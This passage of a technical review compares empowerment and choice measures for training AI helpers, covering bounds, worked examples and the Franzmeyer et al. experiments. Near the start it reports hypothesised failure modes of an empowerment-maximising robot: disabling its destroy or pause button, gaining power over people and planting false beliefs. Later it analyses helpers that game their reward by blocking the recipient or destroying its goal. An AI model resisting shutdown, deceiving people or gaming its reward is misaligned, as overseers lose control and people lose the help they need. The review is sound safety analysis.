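Five successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate as low as 55%. A count of the cells the person could reach would also rise once the door was open and the robot had moved, so the result does not show that the model of beliefs and mistakes was necessary. The grid had only one person in it, so the result does not test the formula for sharing power among people. Heitzig and Potham call it a proof of concept and ask for tests with real people in large environments.

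They also describe ways in which the objective could go wrong:

- The robot might gain more power than the people it serves. If it does research and shares its findings, some may be comprehensible only to the robot.
- It might give people false beliefs about one another, where accurate beliefs would lead them to coordinate badly.
- It would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would lose its help for good. It would usually leave a pause button working, but might disable that too if it considered itself very useful.
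- It might give people the means to harm themselves if it thought they probably wouldn't use them.

I would worry less about the pause button only if the robot judged its own usefulness well, but a robot that people need to pause probably judges it badly.

Heitzig and Potham suggest partial remedies. A designer could penalise the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot's own model predicts. The robot could also plan as if it had a small chance of malfunctioning, or even of turning against people, to keep them from depending on it too much. Heitzig and Potham also call for independent attempts to break the approach.

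### Choosing the goals

The choice of goal distribution alone can decide the result. Turner and colleagues point out that if all the probability goes to a reward for one state, that state has the highest POWER, even if the agent can never leave it. Random rewards worked for attainable utility preservation because breaking something affects many goals at once. They are much less useful when a helper must choose between undamaged rooms, such as the kitchen and the broom cupboards.

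Single-state goals also miss some combinations. Krakovna and colleagues argue that simple goals cover most complex ones, because an agent that keeps each of two vases intact can also do a task that needs both. This holds when the goals don't compete. A person with enough fuel to drive to either of two towns, but not both, scores full value for each town, so the average is the same as if they could visit both. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues define goals over whole paths, so that "never enter the room" can be a goal. Single-state goals can also express this if each state records its history, but the number of states then grows very quickly.

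Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the plain sum over goals with an average weighted by the robot's changing beliefs about what the person wants. A designer could set how fast those beliefs change, and so choose any point between a helper that ignores goals and one that infers them.

The robot should not be able to change the list of goals, whatever it contains. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of score can exploit the choice of goals. Splitting a person's only attainable goal into ten, as with the dial positions, would raise their score by 3.3 bits.

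### The error from assuming optimal behaviour

Optimal values are easier to compute than realistic ones because the helper needs no model of the recipient's mistakes. If the helper models the recipient's actions and the environment correctly, optimal values may overstate what the recipient would attain but never understate it. The overstatement is larger for some options than for others, so it can reverse the helper's decision.

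Suppose a helper can open either a maze with three rooms, each ten correct turns away, or a door to two rooms, each one correct turn away. The maze is better for a perfect recipient, which can attain three goals there and only two through the door. A recipient that gets each turn right 90% of the time and cannot recover from an error has a 0.35 probability of reaching any given room in the maze. Its probabilities of reaching each room add up to 1.05 for the maze and 1.8 for the door, so the door is better for this recipient.

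The shuffled buttons show the same error. An optimal recipient would know how the buttons were wired and press the right one even if it was mislabeled, so its average would be 1 whether or not the labels were correct. A helper using optimal values would therefore have no reason to correct them.

Modelling a person's mistakes can also make a helper more careful. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time. The robot asks for confirmation twice before acting in the 2025 version and once in the 2026 version, which also discounts the time taken by the final, successful round of questions.

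But the robot then depends on its model of the person, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that guarantees derived from such a model apply to the real person only as far as the model is accurate. In the 2025 version, $\beta_h$ can vary from state to state, which gives the robot a reason to move people into states where they make fewer mistakes. It might find them a quiet room if its estimates are good, but if they are poor, it will tend to move people into the states where the model most overrates their ability to avoid mistakes.

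## Where the measures and empowerment disagree

A helper trained on a stand-in for empowerment makes the same choices as one trained on empowerment itself only if the two measures rank the recipient's situations in the same order. Whether they do depends mainly on how random the environment is and how the recipient behaves.

### When a count is exact

In a deterministic environment, empowerment equals the logarithm of discrete choice, provided the recipient gives every action some probability. If the recipient never takes a particular action, discrete choice can leave out states that empowerment includes.

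An environment counts as deterministic here only if the other agents also act deterministically. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compute a person's empowerment by averaging over the robot's possible actions, so a robot that acts at random adds noise even if the physical environment has none.

In the corridor, the recipient starts in cell 3 and has two steps, but now a passer-by tosses a coin to decide whether the door is open when the recipient reaches it. Moving right twice ends in cell 5 half the time and in cell 4 otherwise. The count is still 5, or 2.32 bits, but empowerment is only 2.09 bits because the recipient cannot choose cell 5 reliably.

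### What the entropies include

For any policy, the entropy of the recipient's final state splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(S)}_{\text{entropic choice}} = \underbrace{I(A;S)}_{\text{effective empowerment}} + \underbrace{H(S \mid A)}_{\text{noise}}.$$

This rearranges the definition of mutual information. Entropic choice therefore counts noise as choice. If the measure is conditioned on the helper's actions, so are all three terms, and only noise from other sources remains.

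With the passer-by at the door, a recipient that moves at random has an effective empowerment of 2.00 bits. Moving right twice is the only sequence with an uncertain result. That result has 1 bit of uncertainty, and the recipient picks the sequence one time in nine, so it adds 0.11 bits of noise. Entropic choice is the sum of the two, 2.11 bits, which is slightly more than the empowerment of 2.09 bits.

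Writing $\mathcal{E}$ for empowerment and $\pi$ for the recipient's policy, we can separate two errors that work in opposite directions:

$$EC = \mathcal{E} \;-\; \bigl(\mathcal{E} - I_\pi(A;S)\bigr) \;+\; H_\pi(S \mid A).$$

The term in brackets is the influence that the recipient could have but does not use. It is never negative, because empowerment is the maximum mutual information over all action distributions. Entropic choice can therefore be higher or lower than empowerment, and a close match may only mean that the two errors cancel.

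Swapping the roles of action and state gives the corresponding result for immediate choice:

$$\underbrace{H(A)}_{\text{immediate choice}} = \underbrace{I(A;S')}_{\text{one-step effective empowerment}} + H(A \mid S').$$

The last term is the uncertainty about which action the recipient took, given the next state $S'$. It is large when several actions have the same result. The upper bound that Ellis and colleagues use for their coding assistant comes from this equation.

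Subtracting one equation from the other shows when the two entropies differ over a single step:

$$H(A) - H(S') = H(A \mid S') - H(S' \mid A).$$

Policy entropy is higher than state entropy if duplicate actions raise policy entropy more than noise raises state entropy, and lower if noise has the larger effect. The two can also be equal while both overstate the recipient's control. If the recipient chooses uniformly among four actions, and each action leads to any of the same four states with equal probability, both entropies are 2 bits, although the recipient has no control over which state results.

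### Replacing the maximum with the recipient's policy

Franzmeyer and colleagues state that entropic choice equals empowerment in a deterministic environment when the probing distribution is set to the recipient's policy. Their algebra is correct, but it yields effective empowerment. Fixing the distribution removes the maximisation that empowerment requires, and determinism does not compensate for its absence.

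*C-STEP* (2026) derives the corresponding result for deterministic agents in continuous spaces. It adds a little normally distributed noise of fixed size to the next state, because empowerment could otherwise be infinite. Empowerment is then the maximum next-state entropy over all action distributions, minus a constant that depends only on the size of the noise. The constant does not affect which states rank highest, but ranking states by empowerment still requires maximizing entropy over action distributions.

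In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) call the maximised quantity "potential empowerment" to distinguish it from effective empowerment. They compare an agent that climbs to a mountain peak, from which it could take any of several trails, with one that goes down different trails. A hiker who always takes the same trail from the peak has high potential empowerment but no effective empowerment.

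The difference can reverse a helper's decision. Suppose one room has four exits, and the recipient takes its favourite 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. A second room has two exits, which the recipient uses equally often. Entropic choice is 0.24 bits in the first room and 1 bit in the second, so a helper that maximises entropic choice will steer the recipient to the room with fewer exits. Empowerment is 2 bits in the first room and 1 bit in the second.

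This problem gets worse as the recipient pursues its goal more rationally. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that rational pursuit of a goal tends towards a deterministic policy. If a recipient follows such a policy towards one goal in a deterministic environment, its effective empowerment is zero everywhere, so the measure gives the helper no guidance. Franzmeyer and colleagues avoid this extreme by assuming that the recipient sometimes takes worse actions. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* avoids it by assuming that the person could have a wide variety of goals and acts differently depending on the goal.

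Plain mutual information can also overstate the recipient's influence when the recipient reacts to what it sees. Suppose a lamp turns red or green at random and stays that colour. The recipient then presses a button of the same colour, but neither button is connected to anything. The choice of button reveals the lamp's final colour, so the mutual information between the two is 1 bit, although the recipient had no influence on the lamp.

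Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use directed information to exclude such cases:

$$I(A \to S) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} I(A_{1:t};\, S_t \mid S_{0:t-1}).$$

At each step, directed information counts only what the actions so far add to a prediction of the next state from the earlier states. An earlier state already shows the lamp's colour when the recipient presses the button, so the directed information is zero. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* defines effective empowerment over several steps as plain mutual information under the agents' policies. That definition would count the bit for a recipient that reacts to the lamp.

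The original definition of empowerment avoids the problem by fixing the whole action sequence in advance, but this leaves out any influence the recipient gains by reacting to events.

### An upper bound from attainable goals

Suppose every state is a possible goal and the recipient always takes the action most likely to reach its goal. Its chance of reaching state $s$ when $s$ is the goal is then $m(s) = \max_a P(s \mid a)$. The goal sum is the total of these chances over all states. If the $K$ goals are equally likely, the expected attainable value is the goal sum divided by $K$.

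Heitzig and Potham prove that empowerment is at most the logarithm of the goal sum, which is their measure of power with the exponent $\zeta$ set to 1. A short proof uses Jensen's inequality, the rule that the average of a set of logarithms is at most the logarithm of the average. For any distribution $\omega$ over actions, let $p(s) = \sum_a \omega(a) P(s \mid a)$ be the resulting probability of state $s$. Then

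$$
\begin{aligned}
I(A;S) &= \sum_a \omega(a) \sum_s P(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{P(s \mid a)}{p(s)} \\
&\le \sum_a \omega(a) \sum_s P(s \mid a) \log_2 \frac{m(s)}{p(s)} \\
&= \sum_s p(s) \log_2 \frac{m(s)}{p(s)} \\
&\le \log_2 \sum_s m(s).
\end{aligned}
$$

The second line replaces each probability with the largest one for that state, which cannot lower the total. The third line averages over actions, and the last applies Jensen's inequality. The final expression does not depend on $\omega$, so the bound holds for every distribution over actions, including the one that maximises the mutual information.

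The goal sum has two simple limits of its own. Each $m(s)$ is at most 1, so the sum cannot exceed the number of reachable states. Each $m(s)$ is also at most the sum of $P(s \mid a)$ over the actions, so the goal sum cannot exceed the number of actions. For a recipient that gives every action some probability,

$$\text{empowerment} \;\le\; \log_2(\text{goal sum}) \;\le\; \log_2(\text{discrete choice}).$$

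In the corridor with the passer-by, the recipient can reach each of the first four cells for certain and cell 5 half the time, so the goal sum is 4.5. Its logarithm is 2.17 bits, between the empowerment of 2.09 and the log count of 2.32.

Heitzig and Potham prove the bound for a single choice of action and conjecture that similar inequalities hold over many steps. The same proof works for empowerment over end states if $a$ stands for a whole sequence of actions fixed in advance. If $a$ stands for a policy, the proof also works for Ji and colleagues' version, in which the agent chooses among policies that can react to events.

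The goal sum also appears in information security, where its logarithm is called maximal leakage. Maximal leakage measures how much seeing a system's output can improve someone's chance of guessing a secret that affects the input. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) explains that ordinary mutual information and maximal leakage are Sibson mutual information of orders 1 and infinity. *Generalization Error Bounds Via Rényi-, f-Divergences and Maximal Leakage* (2019) notes that Sibson mutual information never falls as the order rises. Maximal leakage is therefore at least as large as mutual information, which gives a second proof of the bound.

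The bound can be very loose. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (2018) reports that maximal leakage can exceed any fixed multiple of mutual information. If two buttons each produce the intended result 51% of the time and the other button's result 49% of the time, empowerment is about 0.0003 bits and the log goal sum is 0.029 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

The bound also requires that the person always take the best action. Heitzig and Potham note that it stops holding as the person makes more mistakes. If four buttons lead reliably to four rooms, empowerment is 2 bits. A person who presses the right button only half the time has a goal sum of $4 \times 0.5 = 2$, or 1 bit. Empowerment is higher because it measures what the person could do with the buttons, regardless of how often they press the right one.

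With $\zeta$ above 1, the measure penalises unreliable outcomes and can fall below empowerment even for a perfect recipient. For two buttons that give the wrong result 30% of the time, empowerment is 0.12 bits, but Heitzig and Potham's measure at $\zeta = 2$ is $\log_2(2 \times 0.7^2) = -0.03$ bits. What they prove for $\zeta > 1$ is a bound on a different quantity, which subtracts $\zeta - 1$ times the noise before maximising:

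$$\max_\omega \bigl[\, I(A;S) - (\zeta-1)\,H(S \mid A) \,\bigr] \;\le\; \log_2 \sum_s \max_a P(s \mid a)^{\zeta}.$$

### A lower bound from attainable goals

A high chance of attaining goals also guarantees some empowerment. Suppose the recipient's goal $G$ is equally likely to be any of $N$ outcomes, and an observer guesses that the recipient wanted whatever outcome occurred. The guess is right whenever the recipient succeeds. If the recipient fails with average probability $e$, no more often than random guessing would, a result called Fano's inequality limits how uncertain the observer can remain, which gives

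$$I(G;S) \;\ge\; \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(e)$ is the entropy of an event with probability $e$. In a one-step choice, the goal affects the outcome only through the action. The outcome therefore cannot reveal more about the goal than it reveals about the action, so $I(G;S)$ is at most the empowerment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove the corresponding result over many steps, using directed information and counting whole paths.

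For two buttons with a 10% error rate, the lower bound is 0.53 bits, which equals the empowerment. The upper bound is 0.85 bits.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared these quantities in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person had eight actions that led to five outcomes with random probabilities, and every outcome was a possible goal. On average, the lower bound was 0.27 bits, empowerment 0.59 bits and the log goal sum 1.23 bits.

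The measures also often ranked states differently. The rank correlation between empowerment and the lower bound (Kendall's tau) averaged 0.58 within an environment. In these environments the lower bound rises whenever the goal sum does, so the same figure applies to the goal sum. Empowerment and the goal sum therefore agreed on which of two states was better for about 79% of pairs.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues acknowledge that this was a favourable test. Every outcome was a possible goal, so any influence the person had was over things that mattered. The simulated person also always took the best action.

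A second lower bound allows one outcome to satisfy several goals. It uses the share of interactions in which people attained the goal they were pursuing, $\bar P$, and the average number of goals each interaction satisfied, intended or not, $\bar K$:

$$I(G;\text{path}) \;\ge\; \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{\bar K/N} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-\bar K/N}.$$

Suppose there are four possible goals and people attain theirs 90% of the time. If each interaction satisfies one goal on average, the bound is 1.37 bits. If it satisfies two, the bound is 0.53 bits, because people would more often get what they wanted by luck.

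Someone with records of what people wanted and what they got could compute this bound without a simulator. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using it to monitor a system but not to train one, since training would reward the system for distorting the measurement. A positive bound also doesn't show that people are succeeding. If $\bar P$ is zero and each interaction satisfies one of the other goals, the bound is still 0.42 bits.

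Empowerment guarantees nothing about reward without further assumptions. Ji and colleagues prove that, with finitely many states, empowerment sets a lower bound on how well an agent can adapt to a reward it learns about later. The result requires a reward distribution that favours no direction over any other. If the distribution favours some directions, the agent may be unable to adapt at all, even from an empowered state.

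Ji and colleagues show that, in continuous spaces, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow almost no adaptation. For example, an agent that can position a needle very precisely within a one-millimetre range controls many distinguishable outcomes. If the reward changes smoothly with position, all of these outcomes have nearly the same reward.

### Five small cases

The table compares the measures over a single step, in bits. The recipient chooses uniformly at random except where stated. For the log goal sum, the recipient takes the best action for each goal.

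| Case | Log count | State entropy | Policy entropy | Empowerment | Log goal sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions lead to four different states | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Four actions each lead to one of four states at random | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four actions all lead to one state | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four actions lead to four different states, but the recipient takes one 97% of the time and each other 1% | 2 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 2 | 2 |
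| Two actions lead to two states, with the results swapped 10% of the time | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

The random results in the second case might come from another agent that sends the recipient to one of four places regardless of what the recipient does. The recipient still ends up in all four places over time. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* criticises measures of reachability because they would not fall if an assistant took over the decision but left every state accessible. In the four-place example, empowerment would fall from 2 bits to zero.

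In the last case, empowerment and the goal sum both allow for errors but give different scores. Empowerment is 0.53 bits per press, the average rate at which the recipient could send information through the unreliable results by pressing the buttons many times and using a suitable code. The goal sum is 1.8 because each of two goals is attainable 90% of the time. A person who presses a button once to get something they want has little use for a code, so the goal sum describes their situation better.

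This difference can also change which option a helper prefers. Suppose two machines each offer the same two drinks. The first delivers the wrong drink 10% of the time, and the second delivers nothing 30% of the time. Empowerment is 0.53 bits for the first machine and 0.70 for the second, because getting no drink can't be confused with a successful order. If "no drink" also counts as a goal, the log goal sum is 0.85 bits for the first machine and 0.77 for the second. A thirsty person would probably prefer the first machine, but someone allergic to one of the drinks might reasonably prefer the second.

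### When losing a goal raises the score

In a constructed example, the recipient has four actions with values of 3, 0, 0 and 0. It chooses by softmax, so each action's probability is proportional to $e$ raised to its value. It takes the best action 87% of the time and each of the others 4.3% of the time, which gives a policy entropy of 0.76 bits.

If the helper destroys the thing the recipient wanted, all four actions have a value of 0. Once the recipient adjusts, it has no reason to prefer any action and chooses each 25% of the time. Policy entropy rises to 2 bits, so a helper that maximises immediate choice gains 1.24 bits by destroying the recipient's only goal.

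The helper would gain less by making a second action as valuable as the first. The values would then be 3, 3, 0 and 0, and policy entropy would rise to only 1.28 bits. To match the score for destroying the goal, the helper would have to make all four actions equally valuable.

Franzmeyer and colleagues computed immediate choice from a softmax over the recipient's action values in their foraging game, so the example does the same. Choice and reward happened to rise together in that game. But the measure gives the same score to a recipient with four equally good options and one that no longer wants anything, because the action values are equal in both cases.

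If the four actions still lead to four different states, entropic choice rises by the same amount as policy entropy. Discrete choice and empowerment stay at 2 bits, so they give the helper no reason to either destroy or protect the goal. Expected attainable value falls if the list of possible goals includes a goal that depended on what the helper destroyed.

### When the recipient does not know how

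In a second constructed example, only one of 1,000 codes opens a safe, and the recipient does not know which and has one attempt. The safe can end up open or shut, so the log count is 1 bit. Empowerment is also 1 bit, because the probing distribution can put half its weight on the correct code. A recipient that guesses at random opens the safe one time in a thousand, so the entropy of the result is 0.011 bits.

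A helper that maximises the count or empowerment has no reason to tell the recipient the code, since both scores are already at their maximum. The log goal sum is also 1 bit if it is calculated for a recipient that always enters the right code. If it is calculated from what the recipient knows, the chance of opening the safe is 0.001 and the chance of leaving it shut is 1, so the log goal sum is 0.0014 bits. Telling the recipient the code raises that to 1 bit.

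The supplement to Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper includes a version of their measure for people with incomplete knowledge. In that version, people choose actions based on what they remember observing, so two people in the same physical situation can have different amounts of power.

The low entropy of 0.011 bits correctly reflects the recipient's poor chance of opening the safe, but only by accident. Someone who knew the code and chose to keep the safe shut 99.9% of the time would get the same score. A helper therefore cannot tell from entropy alone whether the recipient needs information or has decided to keep the safe shut.

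### Which measure to trust

Expected attainable value with a realistic model of the recipient is the only measure that can handle all four conditions below. It also requires the most from the designer, who must supply a list of goals and a model of what the recipient knows and how it acts. A simpler measure makes sense when the designer can rule out the conditions that make it inaccurate.

| Condition | Measures that mislead | Measures to trust |
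|---|---|---|
| Noise | Discrete choice, entropic choice and immediate choice can count random results as options | Empowerment or expected attainable value |
| Duplicate actions | Immediate choice counts actions with the same result separately | Any of the other measures |
| A settled recipient | Entropic choice and immediate choice give low scores to options the recipient rarely uses | Empowerment or expected attainable value; discrete choice if there is little noise and the recipient sometimes tries every action |
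| Missing knowledge | Discrete choice and empowerment include results that the recipient does not know how to produce | Expected attainable value with a model of what the recipient knows |

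## Training a helper to increase another agent's choice

Once a choice measure becomes a reward, the helper looks for whatever raises it, including things that the designer did not foresee. Franzmeyer and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022, trained helpers on all three of their measures and watched what the helpers learned to do. Their procedure has four steps:

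1. Train the recipient on its own task until its behaviour settles, then freeze its policy.
2. Add a helper that never sees the recipient's reward. At every step, give it the current estimate of the recipient's choice, $C(s_t)$, as its reward.
3. Train the helper to maximise the discounted sum $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, C(s_t)\right]$.
4. Judge the helper by the reward that the recipient collects.

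$C$ can be discrete, entropic or immediate choice. The last step uses information the helper never had, so a helper can score highly in training and still fail the test.

Freezing the recipient gives the helper a stable partner to learn from, but the recipient then cannot adapt to being helped, so its earlier training matters. In the grid experiments, the recipient learned while the other agent moved at random. If the recipient had only ever found the door shut, it would have had no reason to walk towards the door, and opening it later would not have helped.

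How far ahead the helper looks depends on the horizon $n$ used to compute each score and the discount factor $\gamma$ applied to future scores. A score five steps away is multiplied by 0.00001 when $\gamma = 0.1$ and by about 0.17 when $\gamma = 0.7$.

### Doors and dead ends

Franzmeyer and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 3 and 12 and discount factors of 0.1 and 0.7 on two small grids. On the door grid, a door separates the recipient from an apple, and only the helper can open it, by standing on a switch. On the dead-end grid, the apple lies at the end of a narrow, open corridor. The recipient can reach it unaided, so the best a helper can do is stay out of the way. A run counted as a success if the recipient reached the apple.

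With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the helper helped on both grids, opening the door on one and standing well clear of the corridor on the other. With a short horizon and the lower discount factor, it learned no coordinated behaviour on the door grid, and the recipient failed. The worst result came from a short horizon with the higher discount factor. On the dead-end grid, that helper stood in the mouth of the corridor, so the recipient never reached the apple.

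The researchers also ran Du and colleagues' method on both grids at a range of horizons. It opened the door only at horizons from 2 to 5 and avoided blocking the corridor only at horizons 1 and 2, so only a horizon of 2 worked on both grids. Lengthening the horizon made this method start blocking the corridor but made the choice-based helper stop blocking it, so a designer switching between the methods could not keep the same horizon.

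People testing a rival method built both grids by hand. The comparison still shows that a single result for either method at one horizon is weak evidence of how that method will behave at another.

### Why the helper blocks the corridor

Someone in the middle of a room can step in four directions or stay put, but someone at the end of the corridor can only turn back or stay. The helper doesn't know that the recipient wants the apple, and it sees the recipient heading for a place where its score will drop.

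A made-up example shows how the two settings produce this result. The recipient is in a room of five by five cells, next to the mouth of a corridor two cells long, and its goal is the far cell of the corridor. If the way is clear, the recipient reaches the goal in two steps and stays there. The helper can either stand in the corridor's mouth, which makes the recipient wait outside, or stay out of the way in a passage too small for the recipient. The recipient occasionally tries every available move, so discrete choice counts every cell the recipient can reach within $n$ steps.

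| Horizon | Count beside the corridor, way clear | Count in the corridor's mouth | Count at the goal | Count beside the corridor, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 16 | 11 | 6 | 14 |
| 12 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 25 |

At a horizon of 1, the helper loses one point now by blocking, since the count is 4 instead of 5. From the next step onwards it gains, because the count stays at 4 instead of falling to 3 and then 2. Whether blocking pays depends on how much weight the later steps receive. The discounted totals are:

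| Horizon | $\gamma = 0.1$, clear | $\gamma = 0.1$, blocked | $\gamma = 0.7$, clear | $\gamma = 0.7$, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5.3** | 4.4 | 10.4 | **13.3** |
| 3 | **17.2** | 15.6 | 33.5 | **46.7** |
| 12 | **30.0** | 27.8 | **90.0** | 83.3 |

The short-sighted helper leaves the corridor clear at every horizon, but only because it gives little weight to the later drop in the number of cells the recipient can reach. The more patient helper blocks the corridor at horizons 1 and 3. It leaves the corridor clear at horizon 12, because the recipient could then walk back out from the goal and reach any cell in the room. Being in the corridor therefore no longer lowers the count, while blocking the corridor would lower it by two cells.

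Lowering the discount factor would therefore stop the blocking, but it would also leave the helper little reason to walk a long way to a switch. If opening a door adds one cell to the count five steps from now, that adds only 0.00001 to the helper's return at $\gamma = 0.1$. A perfect planner would still go if no other action had a higher return, but a helper learning by trial and error will not be able to distinguish so small a gain from its own estimation errors.

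### What the remedy requires

Franzmeyer and colleagues' remedy is to use a large enough horizon and discount factor. They compare choosing these values to setting the temperature in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which controls how much an agent is rewarded for varying its own actions. Someone still has to know how large the values must be in a given environment, which depends on its layout.

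In the example, the shortest horizon that stops the blocking at every discount factor is 7. Seven steps are enough for the recipient to leave the corridor and reach 23 of the room's 25 cells. A larger room needs a longer horizon, because the recipient must be able to get back to nearly all of it. If the corridor opens onto an unbounded field, no horizon is long enough. The recipient spends two of its $n$ steps leaving the corridor, and the number of cells this puts out of reach grows with $n$. In the field at $\gamma = 0.7$, blocking beats not blocking by 3 points at a horizon of 1 and by 89 points at a horizon of 12.

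The remedy fails even indoors when reaching the goal cannot be undone. If the recipient has to jump down into the last cell and cannot climb back, its count at the goal is 1 at every horizon. With a horizon of 12 and $\gamma = 0.7$, the helper scores 47.5 by leaving the way clear and 83.3 by blocking. Many things people want to do cannot be undone, such as eating a meal, posting a letter or landing a spacecraft. Du and colleagues' copilot hovered for the same reason when its bonus was too large.

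A designer can accidentally create the same problem by ending each training episode when the recipient attains its goal, because the helper's rewards then stop too. With the original corridor, a horizon of 12 and $\gamma = 0.7$, the helper collects 27 beside the corridor and a discounted 18.9 in its mouth, for a total of 45.9, while blocking still earns 83.3. The episode therefore has to continue after the recipient succeeds, or the helper must receive some credit for the steps it loses.

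With a longer horizon, errors in the transition matrix compound over more multiplications, and the assumption that the helper stands still becomes less believable. Lengthening the horizon is also impossible for immediate choice, the measure Franzmeyer and colleagues used in their two larger games, because its horizon is fixed at one step.

### Foraging for apples

In the foraging game, it takes two agents to collect an apple. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained a pair of agents together on a shared reward. They then froze one as the recipient and replaced the other with a new helper, whose only training signal was the recipient's immediate choice. For comparison, they trained another helper on the true reward for collecting apples.

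Over five random seeds, the recipient collected nearly as much reward with the helper trained to increase the recipient's choice as with the one that knew the reward, and far more than with a partner that acted at random. The earlier finding that immediate choice and reward rise together in this game came from partners whose behaviour was fixed, so it could not show what happens when a helper tries to raise the recipient's choice. The training result is better evidence because the helper did raise that choice and the recipient still benefited.

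However, the helper's reward came from the recipient's actual policy, which a helper in the real world would not have access to. The recipient had learned that policy from the true reward, so although the helper never saw the true reward, the number it received at every step depended on what the recipient had learned about apples. For example, the number would rise once a partner joined a recipient waiting at an apple and the two could move on. A helper that had to estimate the policy by watching would receive a noisier signal, and the experiment doesn't show how much noise it could tolerate.

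The recipient was also unusually easy to help. It had learned its policy beside a cooperative partner, so it already went to apples and waited for someone to join it. The new helper only had to learn to join it there. A recipient trained alone would never have collected an apple, and might not have learned to wait beside one.

### Protecting an agent in a game of tag

The game of tag takes place in a continuous space, and the recipient loses reward each time an adversary catches it. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained the adversaries and the recipient without helpers, then froze their policies. They then added a team of helpers rewarded for the recipient's immediate choice, again computed from its policy. The helpers learned to shield the recipient from the adversaries, which should raise the entropy of its next action because a chased agent has few sensible moves.

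The recipient was caught fewer times per episode with these helpers than with no helper, with helpers that moved at random, or with helpers trained only to stay inside the arena. All the trained helpers received a small penalty for crossing the boundary, which sped up training but was unrelated to anyone's choice. Helpers trained with the penalty alone did worse, so the penalty cannot explain the protection.

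The choice-trained helpers also did better than helpers trained on the recipient's own reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues attribute this to catches being rare, so the result need not mean that a helper does better without knowing what the recipient wants. A helper trained on catches gets no information from most steps, and when a catch does happen, it has to work out which of its many earlier moves caused it. A helper trained on the recipient's choice gets a new number at every step, and that number starts to fall while the adversaries are still closing in.

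The explanation is plausible, and it means that the helper with the true reward was poorly trained, so its performance is not an upper limit. A fairer comparison would give that helper feedback at every step too, such as the recipient's distance from the nearest adversary. This would separate the benefit of measuring choice from the benefit of frequent feedback.

Taking the median over five networks made the reward less noisy and probably also harder to exploit. If one network overestimates the entropy at some position, the helper gains nothing from that error unless at least two others overestimate it too.

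### Sharing resources

Another environment tested whether helpers would share resources with the recipient. The recipient failed in 33.6% of cases when the other agent acted at random, and in 8.1% when the helper was trained on the recipient's reward. Helpers trained to increase the recipient's choice did about as well as those trained on its reward, with failure rates between 7.1% and 8.2%.

The lowest of these rates is one percentage point better than the supervised helper's. Detecting a gap that small at two standard errors would take about 5,600 independent trials of each helper, so they probably performed about equally well. We learn more from this result about the kind of task than about which helper is better. When two agents draw on the same supply, the recipient can use whatever the helper leaves, so taking less serves almost any goal the recipient could have.

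The same is true of being chased and of needing a partner to collect any apple. In each of these games, the recipient's main problem reduces both its choices and its reward. The dead-end grid is the only experiment in which the recipient's goal was in a place with few choices, and there the helper's success depended on its settings.

### Attempts by others

Other researchers have rarely tested the choice reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, for example, left choice-based helpers out of its comparisons.

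One independent attempt to train such a helper failed. *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions* (2023), an anonymous and unreviewed report, describes a grid with a dividing wall, two doors and a single key. The recipient planned a few moves ahead towards a goal beyond the wall, assuming the helper would not move. The helper saw a low-resolution image of the grid with the goal masked out. After a million training steps, the helper trained to increase the recipient's choice had learned almost nothing, and episodes still ran to about their limit of 1,000 steps. A helper trained to reduce the recipient's distance from its goal did learn to help.

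The anonymous researchers had expected the choice reward to do better and suspected a fault in their own implementation. They do not say which choice measure they used or over what horizon. If the horizon was shorter than the time needed to fetch the key, open a door and walk through, the score would hardly have changed until the helper had nearly finished the job, leaving the helper little to learn from. The failure is weak evidence against the method, but it suggests that the method is not easy to reproduce from its description.

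### Checking a trained helper

A rising choice score is no evidence that a helper is helping. In the constructed corridor, the helper raises its score by blocking the recipient. In all the useful tests, the tester gives the recipient goals that the helper doesn't know.

The tester should train the helper at several horizons, including one long enough for the recipient to enter the deepest dead end, come out and cross the surrounding space. The tester should repeat this with at least two discount factors, since the blocking appeared only when a short horizon was combined with the higher discount factor. If the helper's behaviour changes between neighbouring settings, the tester should find out why before trusting any of the settings. A setting that works in one building may fail in another with longer corridors or bigger rooms.

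Evaluators should test the helper on goals that offer little choice, such as those in corridors, corners and small rooms, and include some that the recipient cannot undo. They should report the results for each goal separately, because a helper that blocks one goal out of twenty and assists with the rest still has an average success rate of 95%. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% for a goal, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 trials of that goal without a failure.

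A helper trained mostly on common goals can fail when the recipient has a rare one. In the two-door experiment in *Preserving Agency in Reinforcement Learning under Unknown, Evolving and Under-Represented Intentions*, one helper trained on the recipient's reward while most goals lay along the top row of the grid. It succeeded in 60% of episodes when tested on goals from that distribution and in none when most goals were at the bottom. Replaying unusual goals more often during training changed these figures to 40% and 70%. These percentages are rough because each test had only ten episodes, and zero successes out of ten is compatible with a true rate of up to 26%. A helper that ignores the recipient's reward should in principle avoid this bias towards common goals, but the bias can return if the helper estimates choice from the recipient's past behaviour, because it will have seen the recipient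 go to the common goals far more often.

The same researchers suggest testing a helper by changing the recipient's goal partway through an episode. They expected that a helper that was used to fixed goals might pen the recipient in near its goal to stop it from wandering off by mistake. Their trial was inconclusive because the helper mostly stood still, but the test is easy to run and would show whether a helper still leaves the recipient room to change its goal.

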